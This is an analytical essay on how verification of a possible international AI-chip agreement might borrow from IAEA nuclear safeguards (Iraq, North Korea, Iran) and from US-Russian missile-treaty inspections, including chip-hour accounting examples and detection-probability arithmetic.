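An inspector can check how the holder used the chips by treating computing as a flow and comparing the chip-hours available with the chip-hours that the declared work should have needed. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Baker and colleagues point out that cloud companies already bill in chip-hours, and that electricity meters on the servers could count them.

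Converting a declared job into chip-hours takes one formula:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (maximum operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that the job achieves. The inspector uses it to calculate the chip-hours the job used, then subtracts that figure from the chip-hours available. The remainder is the computing equivalent of material unaccounted for (MUF).

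Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The operator declares one training run of 9 × 10^24 operations. An H100 can perform at most about 3.56 × 10^18 16-bit operations an hour.

| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.3 million | 0.9 million (12%) |
| 50% | 5.1 million | 2.1 million (30%) |

Raising the assumed utilisation from 40% to 50% more than doubles the unexplained amount. Baker and colleagues report that training runs commonly reach around 50%, but that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90% depending on the job, hardware and software. Inspectors may know exactly how many chip-hours were available, but their estimate of how many the declared job needed can be far less certain than the weight of plutonium in a plant.

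A cautious inspector assumes high utilisation, because an operator could otherwise run the declared job efficiently and use the time saved for a secret one. But an honest operator who achieves only 40% utilisation will then appear to be hiding computation. At 50% utilisation, the 2.1 million unexplained chip-hours would be enough for another 3.8 × 10^24 operations, over 40% of the operations in the declared run. At a data centre ten times as large, the same percentages would leave room for a secret run about four times the size of the declared run in this example.

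Measuring the operations directly would not remove the ambiguity. During training, chips often repeat calculations because storing the earlier results would take too much memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator declares a training run of 10^25 operations, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The extra operations may be repeated calculations or a second, undeclared training run.

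Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could limit how much repetition is allowed, and that inspectors could help operators run their jobs more efficiently. If a gap remains, the inspector could ask for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely, and in an extreme case demand that the operator switch the chips off. They also propose partial penalties for ambiguous findings, because a cheater might otherwise spread a large violation over many small gaps. Such penalties would address the computing equivalent of hiding diverted material in "material unaccounted for" (MUF), but they would sometimes penalise operators who are merely inefficient.

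The comparison with nuclear material also fails because nobody can store a chip-hour. If inspectors doubt last year's plutonium accounts, they can measure what is still in the plant. But if a data centre's meters failed in March, counting its chips in December will not show what they computed in March. Inspectors would need records from March, and they could re-execute only jobs for which the operator had kept the data.

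Accounting for every chip-hour would not show that the work was permitted. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when a state places undeclared uranium in a declared reactor to make plutonium. All the declared fuel can still be accounted for, so the IAEA monitors the power of some research reactors to see whether they have run in a way that could have produced undeclared plutonium. In a data centre, electricity use shows that the chips were working but is much weaker evidence of what they were working on, since permitted and forbidden training runs can draw the same power.

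Negotiators would also have to decide how many unexplained operations matter. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics and changes slowly, but the computing needed for a given AI capability falls as algorithms improve. A gap in the accounts that was harmless when states signed an agreement could therefore be large enough for a dangerous model a few years later.

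## Iraq, North Korea and Iran: what inspectors found and what followed

Iraq, North Korea and Iran each joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepted IAEA safeguards and hid nuclear work from the agency. Routine inspections missed Iraq's weapons programme for about nine years. In North Korea, inspectors established within months that the government's first declaration was false. In Iran, they spent four years tracking a growing stock of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. Inspectors' findings alone did not end any of these programmes.

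IAEA inspectors cannot punish a state. They report through the agency's director general to its 35-state Board of Governors. If the Board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's statute requires the Board to report the breach to the UN Security Council. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion article, notes that the Board still decides when a violation is serious enough to report and how long to wait. The Council can then impose sanctions, but only with nine of 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States and China are permanent members, so the Council could not enforce an AI agreement against either.

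### Iraq before 1991

In the 1980s Iraq declared research reactors and their fuel at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre near Baghdad. The fuel contained enough highly enriched uranium for roughly one bomb. Inspectors checked the fuel about twice a year and accounted for all of it. They had no routine access to buildings there that held no declared material, and Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium in some of those buildings.

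Iraq had begun this work in about 1982, after Israel bombed an unfinished reactor at Tuwaitha. Its main method used calutrons, which send a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field, where the lighter uranium-235 bends more sharply and collects separately. Iraq's declaration was correct about the reactor fuel but omitted all the calutron plants it had built at other sites.

Inspectors learned of the calutrons only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 Security Council Resolution 687 ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear-weapons material and facilities and to admit inspectors, including to sites it had not declared. Iraq's first declarations left out enrichment. An Iraqi defector and American satellite images pointed inspectors to the missing equipment. In late June Iraqi guards kept inspectors out of two military sites, and at the second, soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors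 photographed trucks driving away with calutron parts. Iraq admitted on 7 July that it had been enriching uranium. The IAEA's Board found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement on 18 July, and the Security Council condemned Iraq in Resolution 707 in August.

Iraq hid the most serious part of its nuclear programme until August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. The government then admitted that after invading Kuwait in 1990 it had planned to take the highly enriched uranium out of the inspected reactor fuel and build a bomb by the following spring. Inspectors had verified the fuel in November 1990 and found nothing missing. They visited about every six months, so Iraq might have finished the bomb before they noticed that fuel was missing. American-led bombing in January 1991 stopped the work.

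After the war, inspectors helped end Iraq's programme. They destroyed equipment and buildings, and by February 1994 the IAEA had removed the last of the highly enriched uranium. But Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, and Resolution 687 let inspectors remove or destroy what they found. The United States and China are very unlikely to grant inspectors such powers over their data centres.

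### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's first reform after Iraq came in 1992, when its Board asked states to send the design of a new plant as soon as they decide to build it. Under the old rule, a state normally did not have to send the design until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could build most of the plant without telling the IAEA. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026), a report on Iran, notes that among states with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, only Iran does not apply the newer rule.

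A larger reform followed in May 1997, when the Board approved the model Additional Protocol, which a state can sign in addition to its safeguards agreement. The Protocol extends the state's declaration to activities that involve no nuclear material. The state has to describe every building on a nuclear site, its uranium mines, its research on enrichment and its manufacture of centrifuge parts, and report its exports of specialised equipment.

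Under the protocol, inspectors can visit places without declared material, usually on 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there on two hours' notice or less. They may also take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with cloths and sending the dust to a laboratory, which can identify uranium or plutonium in particles too small to see.

With these rights, inspectors could have entered the other buildings at Tuwaitha. The calutron plants elsewhere would have been harder to find, because inspectors need a reason, such as an inconsistency in the state's reports, to ask for access to an undeclared site. The protocol is also voluntary. More than 140 states have brought one into force, but a government with a secret programme can decline to sign one or stop applying it, as Iran later did.

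A similar protocol for AI chips would cover buildings and purchases as well as the chips. An operator would list every hall on a data-centre site, including empty ones, and report orders for large transformers, cooling plants and high-speed network equipment. An order for 50 megawatts of cooling at a site with 10 megawatts of declared chips would give inspectors reason to request a visit.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

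Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002. By then, Security Council Resolution 1441 had given Iraq a last chance to disarm and inspectors access to any site. Iraq declared that it had no nuclear weapons programme.

The IAEA carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites in just over three months. It also tested American and British claims. The United States had argued that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes for centrifuges, but inspectors found no evidence that the tubes were for anything except rockets. Documents that supposedly showed Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

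The United States rejected this conclusion, and Vice President Dick Cheney publicly said he thought ElBaradei was wrong. The invasion began on 20 March. The Iraq Survey Group, which the US government sent to search the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

By 2003 the IAEA knew Iraq's scientists and sites, could go anywhere and was looking for undeclared work, so its failure to find any was much stronger evidence than a clean inspection in 1989. Sceptics still had a reasonable argument before the war, because inspectors had once missed a large programme in Iraq. The case for war also included chemical and biological weapons, about which a separate UN team had unanswered questions. The Survey Group later found no stockpiles of those weapons.

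The inspectors were right about Iraq's nuclear programme, but this did not change the decision to invade. Iraq's earlier deception had made its accusers reluctant to believe a clean result. Inspections therefore did not give Iraq the protection from false accusations that supporters of verification often say honest parties gain.

### North Korea's first declaration

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but delayed its safeguards agreement until April 1992. In its first declaration, that May, it reported that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, extracting about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods. The rods came from a small reactor at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site. Inspectors visited the reactor and the building where North Korea had separated the plutonium, and wiped surfaces there to collect samples.

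The samples contradicted the declaration because plutonium keeps a kind of clock. Some of it is plutonium-241, which turns into another element, americium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, and new americium then starts to build up. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining plutonium-241 atom, and t is the number of years since the separation, then

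R ≈ e^(0.0485 × t) − 1

The number 0.0485 is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 14.3. The formula gives a ratio of about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. Plutonium that North Korea had separated in March 1990 should have had a ratio of about 12% in the summer of 1992. The IAEA's samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

A sample that mixes dust from two separations gives a date somewhere between them, so inspectors needed samples from several places. As an independent test, they also compared the separated plutonium with the plutonium left in the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium. If all the plutonium had come from one batch of fuel, the two should have had the same make-up. They did not, so at least some of the waste came from fuel that North Korea had not declared.

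Neither test could show how much plutonium North Korea had separated. The undeclared amount might have been a few grams, or it might have been enough for one or two bombs, as American intelligence agencies later estimated. To find out, inspectors wanted to examine two sites near Yongbyon that appeared to be hidden waste stores in American satellite images.

Inspectors of AI chips will have no equivalent of these samples, because a training run leaves a processor with no residue that a laboratory could date.

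### From the refused inspection to the 2006 test

In February 1993 the IAEA asked North Korea for a special inspection, a procedure for visiting places outside the routine schedule when the information a state provides is inadequate. North Korea refused. The agency has resorted to the procedure only one other time, in 1992, when Romania invited a special inspection to clear up the old regime's secret work.

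The Board gave North Korea a month to comply after seeing the satellite images. On 12 March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April, less than a year after the first inspection. In May the Council passed Resolution 825, which asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect, but still kept inspectors away from the two sites.

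The best remaining evidence was in the reactor's fuel, which consisted of about 8,000 rods. Measurements of a few hundred rods from known positions could have shown whether North Korea had replaced part of the fuel in 1989. In May and June 1994, North Korean technicians removed the rods so quickly, and kept so little record of their positions, that the IAEA could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history.

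The United States considered air strikes and sought sanctions, then negotiated. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea shut down its reactor and stopped separating plutonium and building two larger reactors. In return it was to receive two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until they were ready. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze. North Korea did not have to answer the questions about its past nuclear work until much of the construction of the power reactors was finished, and it never answered them.

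The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, and the oil deliveries stopped. In December North Korea cut the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it again announced its withdrawal from the treaty. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in February, but the Council imposed no sanctions until it adopted Resolution 1718, five days after North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006.

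North Korea had a uranium enrichment programme, and in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall of centrifuges. The inspectors at Yongbyon had been monitoring plutonium facilities, a different route to the bomb. Similarly, inspectors who watched only a country's large training clusters would miss a developer who moved training to smaller, undeclared sites.

### Iran, from Natanz to the 2015 agreement

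In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building two undeclared nuclear facilities, an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Under the 180-day rule, Iran did not yet have to declare the Natanz plant, but in 2003 inspectors established earlier violations. Iran had imported uranium in 1991 without reporting it and had secretly tested centrifuges with uranium at a workshop in Tehran.

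For months, Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at the workshop, and it renovated the site in the meantime. The inspectors still found particles of highly enriched uranium there. Iran blamed contaminated second-hand parts from abroad, and the IAEA later found that most of the evidence supported this. Sampling had exposed a concealed activity, but finding out where the particles came from took further investigation.

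Iran agreed to apply an Additional Protocol in December 2003, during negotiations with Britain, France and Germany. The Board found Iran in breach in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. Iran stopped applying the protocol the same month. The Council passed six resolutions between 2006 and 2010, four of which imposed new or wider sanctions. Meanwhile, Iran installed thousands of centrifuges and secretly began building a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran declared the plant in September 2009, days before the United States, Britain and France revealed it.

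The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers limited enrichment to 3.67% uranium-235, enough for power-station fuel, and Iran's stock of enriched uranium to 300 kg. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium out of the country and removed about two thirds of its centrifuges. The US government estimated that Iran would then need a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, up from two or three months. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol again and let the IAEA monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts. If Iran and the agency disagreed about a visit to an undeclared site, a set procedure limited the dispute to 24 days.

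The Security Council endorsed the agreement and asked the IAEA to verify it and to alert the Council at any time if it had reasonable grounds for concern (resolution reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The IAEA (2025) put the cost of this monitoring, together with the Additional Protocol in Iran, at €10.4 million a year, enough to buy roughly 300 H100s at a typical price of about $40,000 each.

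Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but the United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. President Trump's main objections were that the limits would expire and did not cover missiles, and inspections of enrichment plants could not have resolved either one. From July 2019, Iran exceeded the limits one after another, often announcing the step in advance, and the IAEA confirmed each breach within days.

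### Enrichment to 60%

In April 2021 Iran began to enrich uranium to 60%, far above the 2015 limit. Weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to about 90%, but most of the enrichment work is done before uranium reaches 60%. Producing 25 kg of 90% uranium from natural uranium takes about 4,800 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment work, under typical assumptions about the waste. Producing the same amount from 42 kg of uranium already at 60% takes only about 60 units.

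The Institute for Science and International Security estimated in its *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) that by November 2024 Iran was able to produce its first 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium in a week or less. It warned that the IAEA could struggle to notice in time if Iran delayed the agency's inspectors. The IAEA's monthly timeliness goal for such material was therefore too slow. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, inspectors went to Iranian facilities almost every day before June 2025. These visits improved their chances of noticing in time, as long as Iran let them in.

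Iran was already limiting what inspectors could see. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended access to its centrifuge workshops, and in June 2022 it removed cameras that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 agreement. The IAEA still inspected the uranium at declared plants but no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had. Iran could in principle have built a small secret plant with unrecorded machines.

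The agency was also investigating uranium traces found at sites Iran had never declared. Western officials suspect the traces come from a weapons programme that ended in 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). Iran denies having sought nuclear weapons. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate with the investigation breached its safeguards agreement.

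On the same day, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities that morning, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month.

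The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the bombing started. If all of it was enriched to 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the stock, but they later lost track of it.

### Iran in late 2026

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on a procedure for new inspections, and inspectors returned to many of the undamaged facilities. The UN sanctions from before the 2015 agreement came back into force that month, though Russia and China reject this. In November, the IAEA's Board demanded information about the uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo procedure the same day.

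In February 2026 satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at a tunnel entrance in Isfahan, where Iran had stored much of its most highly enriched uranium. Such images cannot show whether a truck is carrying uranium or building materials. The IAEA asked to check the tunnels, and Iran refused. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the remaining inspections stopped.

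Under a June 2026 memorandum between Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, a final agreement was to settle what happened to the uranium. One option was to dilute it in Iran under IAEA supervision. Three weeks later, Trump declared the memorandum over, according to the text of the IAEA's November report published in Persian by Tabnak, an Iranian news site.

On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. It had found the breach fifteen months earlier and had put off the referral three times. In a statement to the Board, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the UK government argued that the extra time had not led to better cooperation. China and Russia voted against the referral. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that they soon vetoed a US-backed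 panel of experts to monitor the sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

In its report of 13 November, the IAEA could not give the size or location of the 60% stock, or of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. It also did not know exactly where the newly declared Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of the 60% uranium is still at one site (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. Director general Rafael Grossi told the Board that the only inspections in the previous three months had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy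 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

The agency has concluded that it cannot rule out that Iran diverted this uranium, though it has not found that Iran did so. Under Iran's safeguards agreement, that conclusion is enough for the Board to act.

Iran argues that normal inspections are impossible while the United States and Israel threaten to attack. In late November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections of bombed sites while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Grossi has said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but that safeguards obligations continue under all circumstances.

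Iranian officials also claim that information from inspections could help an attacker choose targets. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial hostile to Iran, replies that openness is the best protection against attack. The June 2025 bombing casts doubt on this, because it began while inspectors were still working in the country. Iran's fear is a poor excuse for closing undamaged laboratories that the agency has known about for decades. But it is a serious obstacle to establishing where the uranium is now, because that information would be just as useful to an attacker. States might hesitate for the same reason to declare a hidden data centre that a rival had threatened to destroy.

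### Detecting without halting

These cases give considerable support to the claim that safeguards detect violations but do not stop them. North Korea tested a bomb 14 years after inspectors caught its false declaration, and Iran accumulated uranium enriched to 60% while under inspection. War and its aftermath ended Iraq's programme. Bombing damaged Iran's programme but also ended most of the inspections there.

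Detection was often too slow to be of much use, and the political response added further delay.

| Case | Secret work began | Evidence of it emerged | Board reported it to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | About 1982 | 1991 | July 1991 |
| North Korea | 1989 | 1992 | April 1993 |
| Iran, secret enrichment work | 1985 | 2002–03 | February 2006 |
| Iran, uranium traces | Before 2003, as Western officials suspect | From 2018 | September 2026 |

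The Board took weeks to report Iraq to the Security Council and about eight years to report Iran over the uranium traces. The difference came from politics rather than the strength of the evidence. Iraq had just lost a war and had no one on the Council to protect it, whereas Western governments had reasons to keep negotiating with Iran, and Russia and China had reasons to shield it. The slow American response to Megaspeed suggests that commercial interests can cause similar delays. A large AI training run takes months, so a procedure as slow as those against Iran would end long after the model was finished.

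But discovering a violation can reduce or delay it even without ending it. North Korea's small reactor could make about 6 kg of plutonium a year, so over the eight years of the freeze it would have made about 48 kg, or six significant quantities. The two larger reactors would have added far more if North Korea had finished them. The freeze grew out of the crisis that began with the IAEA's samples, so detection helped bring it about. The threat of force and the offer of oil and reactors also contributed much.

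The 2015 agreement held down Iran's stock of enriched uranium for about three and a half years. Such an agreement needs inspectors, even if they did not bring it about, because the six powers would hardly have lifted sanctions on Iran's word alone. Iran kept its knowledge and many of its centrifuges, so it could rebuild the stock quickly, but it did so after the United States had left the agreement. The later growth is therefore weak evidence that inspections would have failed if the agreement had stayed intact.

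Inspections also seem to have made cheating more expensive. Iraq had highly enriched uranium in its declared fuel throughout the 1980s, but it spent years and enormous sums on calutrons to enrich uranium instead of diverting that fuel. By the time it planned to use the fuel, it was preparing for war and no longer expected to appear compliant. Iran put its Fordow plant inside a mountain at great expense, but safeguards were not the only reason, because it also feared air strikes.

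Detection did not always lead to sanctions. The UN imposed sanctions on Iran following the IAEA's findings, and the sanctions probably helped bring Iran to negotiations before 2015. But the UN imposed none on North Korea over its nuclear programme until the country had tested a bomb, and Iraq was already under sanctions for invading Kuwait when inspectors found the calutrons.

Much of the crucial information also came from outside the inspectorate. An exile group revealed Natanz, defectors helped expose Iraq's work, and American satellites found the suspected waste stores in North Korea. Inspectors then established facts more credibly than governments with an interest in the outcome could have. They also discovered for themselves that North Korea's plutonium history was false. An inspectorate for AI chips would therefore need permission to use tips and intelligence from states, and enough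 expertise to reject bad information, as the IAEA did with the Niger documents.

Using outside intelligence can also make inspectors look like spies. The Business Times reports that in November 2026 the United States offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran complained that the reward could tempt IAEA staff. Grossi had to assure Iran that his inspectors would protect confidential information. Engineers who inspect AI data centres could be offered even more, because a rival company might pay for what they see.

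### What three failures can show

Safeguards are also meant to deter cheating, and a government that is deterred leaves nothing for inspectors to find. Studying only the violators therefore cannot show how many governments inspections deterred. There would be three violators if three governments wanted a secret bomb programme and inspections deterred none of them, but also if 23 wanted one and inspections deterred 20.

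The IAEA drew safeguards conclusions for 179 states for 2025, after inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). This count does not show how many states safeguards kept from seeking nuclear weapons, because most of the 179 probably never wanted them. Safeguards made a difference to those states only if some would have changed their minds had they been unable to check on a neighbour.

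Iraq, North Korea and Iran show that inspection does not guarantee compliance. Inspectors can check the wrong buildings, lack access to the right ones, or report a violation to governments that do not act. The three cases do not establish how often inspections succeed. They also do not show that a stronger inspectorate would fail in the same way, because in 1991 the inspectors in Iraq lacked rights that most states have since granted.

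South Africa is a useful comparison because its government wanted the inspection to succeed. It built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. After disclosing the programme in 1993, it gave the IAEA historical operating records and access to former weapons sites. Inspectors reconstructed how much highly enriched uranium the country had made and found no sign that its declaration was incomplete. As with North Korea's plutonium, they had to account for years of past production, but South Africa's operators helped them.

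## Missile treaties and what carries over to chips

Under their missile treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, inspected each other directly, without an organisation like the IAEA. Their inspectors counted whole missiles and launchers. Counting chips is more like this than like weighing plutonium. The system worked for as long as both governments wanted it. The last of these treaties expired in February 2026, and by December they had not begun to negotiate a replacement.

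### Thirteen years at the factory gate

The first US-Soviet missile agreements, in 1972, relied on satellites because the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 added inspections on the ground. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and the two countries destroyed more than 2,600 of them.

Each side also kept inspectors living outside one of the other's factories, the Americans beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets near a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. The first teams arrived on 2 July 1988, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. For up to 13 years, inspectors could watch the gates day and night and patrol the fence, but they could not enter the plants.

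*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a 2023 paper by Mauricio Baker, describes how these inspections worked. Anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a few designated gates, with advance notice. Sensors or cameras monitored the rest of the fence. At the gate, inspectors looked at each large load, measured or weighed it, and could X-ray it if they still had doubts.

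The X-ray scanner mattered at Votkinsk because the plant made both the banned SS-20 and other missiles, as The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* explains. An SS-20 could have left in a railcar that supposedly held a permitted intercontinental missile. The scanner arrived late, and Senator Jesse Helms, who opposed the treaty, used the delay to argue that nobody could verify peace. A joint commission in Geneva handled complaints from both plants, and gate monitoring was a major topic in its first 18 months, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

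The United States later accused Russia of secretly developing a missile banned by the INF Treaty. Baker reports that the accusation came about five years after the work began. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. We can learn little from this case about gate monitoring, because the treaty's right to inspect had lapsed in 2001 and the evidence came from American intelligence. Baker tentatively judges the detection adequate, since Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles even five years after the accusation. Detection that took five years would be useless for AI, because a forbidden model would be several generations old by then.

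Baker suggests that inspectors could watch the gates of chip factories in the same way. Their job would be harder than at Votkinsk, where inspectors could ignore any box too small for a missile, because they would have to check small packages too. Processors are made on silicon discs called wafers, each holding about 60 processors the size of an H100. One person can lift a standard carrier of 25 wafers, which holds about 1,500 processors, though these would still need to be combined with memory before they were usable. Baker also suggests putting meters on the chip-making machines and checking the factory's purchases of materials.

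### Counting under START and New START

The START treaty of 1991 extended inspections to long-range missiles and allowed each side 28 inspections a year. New START, which took effect in February 2011, allowed 18. Ten were "Type One" inspections, at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight were "Type Two" inspections, at sites with only non-deployed ones. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the lower limit did not weaken verification, because one Type One visit could verify data that had required two visits under START. Each side used all 18 in 2011, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012).

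New START limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Each side gave the other a database of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with a unique identifier for every missile and bomber. According to *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a US government commentary, keeping the database current required each country to report within five days that it had taken a missile out of its launcher, and to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory. The 48-hour notice was meant to let the other side's satellites follow the missile. It replaced the inspectors at the Votkinsk gate, whom the negotiators reportedly considered expensive and not very useful.

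The treaties also needed rules about what to count. START assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, even if a particular missile carried fewer. New START counted the warheads mounted on missiles but still assigned each bomber a fixed count of one. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so an actual count would have been zero. Counting chips in H100-equivalents also uses a fixed number, since it rates a chip at its maximum speed even when the chip is idle.

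| Rule for missiles | Counterpart for chips | Weakness for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Unique identifier on each missile | Identifier in each chip | Someone can move a label, so inspectors need an electronic check |
| 48 hours' notice before a missile leaves the factory | Notice before each shipment | Satellites cannot tell a truck of chips from any other truck |
| Report within five days of a change in status | Report when a chip moves or fails | Repairs would generate far more reports |
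| A launch canister counts as full once it has left the factory with a missile | A sealed box counts as full | The rule exposes hidden chips but helps a holder whose boxes contain replicas |

The last row reflects a difference in how people cheat. Inspectors enforcing a missile limit look for extra missiles because a country that breaks the limit wants to appear to have fewer than it has, whereas a chip smuggler wants to hide that chips are missing from the site. An agreement that capped the number of chips and also banned their diversion would need inspectors to look for extra chips and missing ones.

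### One visit to a missile base

Suppose Russia declares that a base has 40 missiles with three warheads each. American inspectors fly to Russia at short notice and name the base after they land. The Russians tell them how many missiles are there that day and how many warheads each one carries. The inspectors then choose a missile. The crew opens its front end and puts a soft cover over the objects inside, so the inspectors can count them without seeing their design.

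The inspectors count four objects. The hosts say the fourth is ballast, which the treaty does not count, so the inspectors test it with a radiation detector. If it is nuclear, the declaration is false.

This visit checks one missile out of 40. If one missile in ten across the whole Russian force carried an extra warhead, ten such visits a year would have a detection probability of

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

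After three years, the probability of detection would be about 96%. These figures assume that all ten visits go to missile bases and that the crew cannot unload the chosen missile first. The United States could tolerate a modest probability of detection because small violations hardly mattered. With 500 missiles, Russia would have gained 50 warheads, about 3% of the limit.

A much smaller share of the world's chips could matter. A hundred thousand chips are about 0.5% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted. Inspectors would need about 600 random checks, rather than 29, for a 95% chance of finding one of them missing from a complete declaration.

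The visit works because Russia declares a number for each base. Baker points out that if Russia gave only a national total, the Americans would have to know about many of its missile sites to expose a lie. An AI agreement should therefore require figures for each hall and rack, so that inspectors could expose a lie by finding one false entry. As with the soft cover, an operator could hide cabling and screens from inspectors who only need to identify the chips in a few servers.

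### How the inspections ended

The United States and Russia both suspended New START inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic. In August 2022 Russia told the United States that it was closing its sites to inspectors. TASS's *FACTBOX* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, reports Moscow's complaint that Western sanctions over the war in Ukraine kept its inspectors' aircraft from flying to the United States and made visas and payments difficult, giving the Americans a one-sided advantage. Russia later suspended its participation in the treaty.

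New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump called it a "badly negotiated deal" that was being "grossly violated", according to The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). He had turned down President Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's main limits while they worked out a new agreement. At a meeting in Shenzhen in November, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but no negotiations had followed when the Arms Control Association published *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

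Whatever Russia's motive, its complaint shows how ordinary sanctions can obstruct inspections. The United States and China already restrict each other's technology companies, so an AI agreement should exempt inspectors' flights, visas, payments and equipment from sanctions in advance. It would also need a rule for emergencies. START let either country suspend almost all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis, and governments that use AI for defence may ask for a similar exception.

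### What 33 treaties have in common

In April 2026, about 60 professionals, researchers and students spent two days working with a database of arms control agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. During this research sprint, Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, recording whether the inspectors came from the states themselves, an organisation created by the treaty, or an existing organisation. Their main result was that organisations supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of multilateral cases and 4.9% of bilateral ones. The article does not give the counts behind these percentages, but if each mechanism is either bilateral or multilateral, the only split that fits is 18 of 38 multilateral cases and 3 of 61 bilateral ones. The tenfold difference would then depend on three bilateral cases, though it would still be large if there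 had been six. Several mechanisms often come from the same treaty, so the 99 are not independent pieces of evidence.

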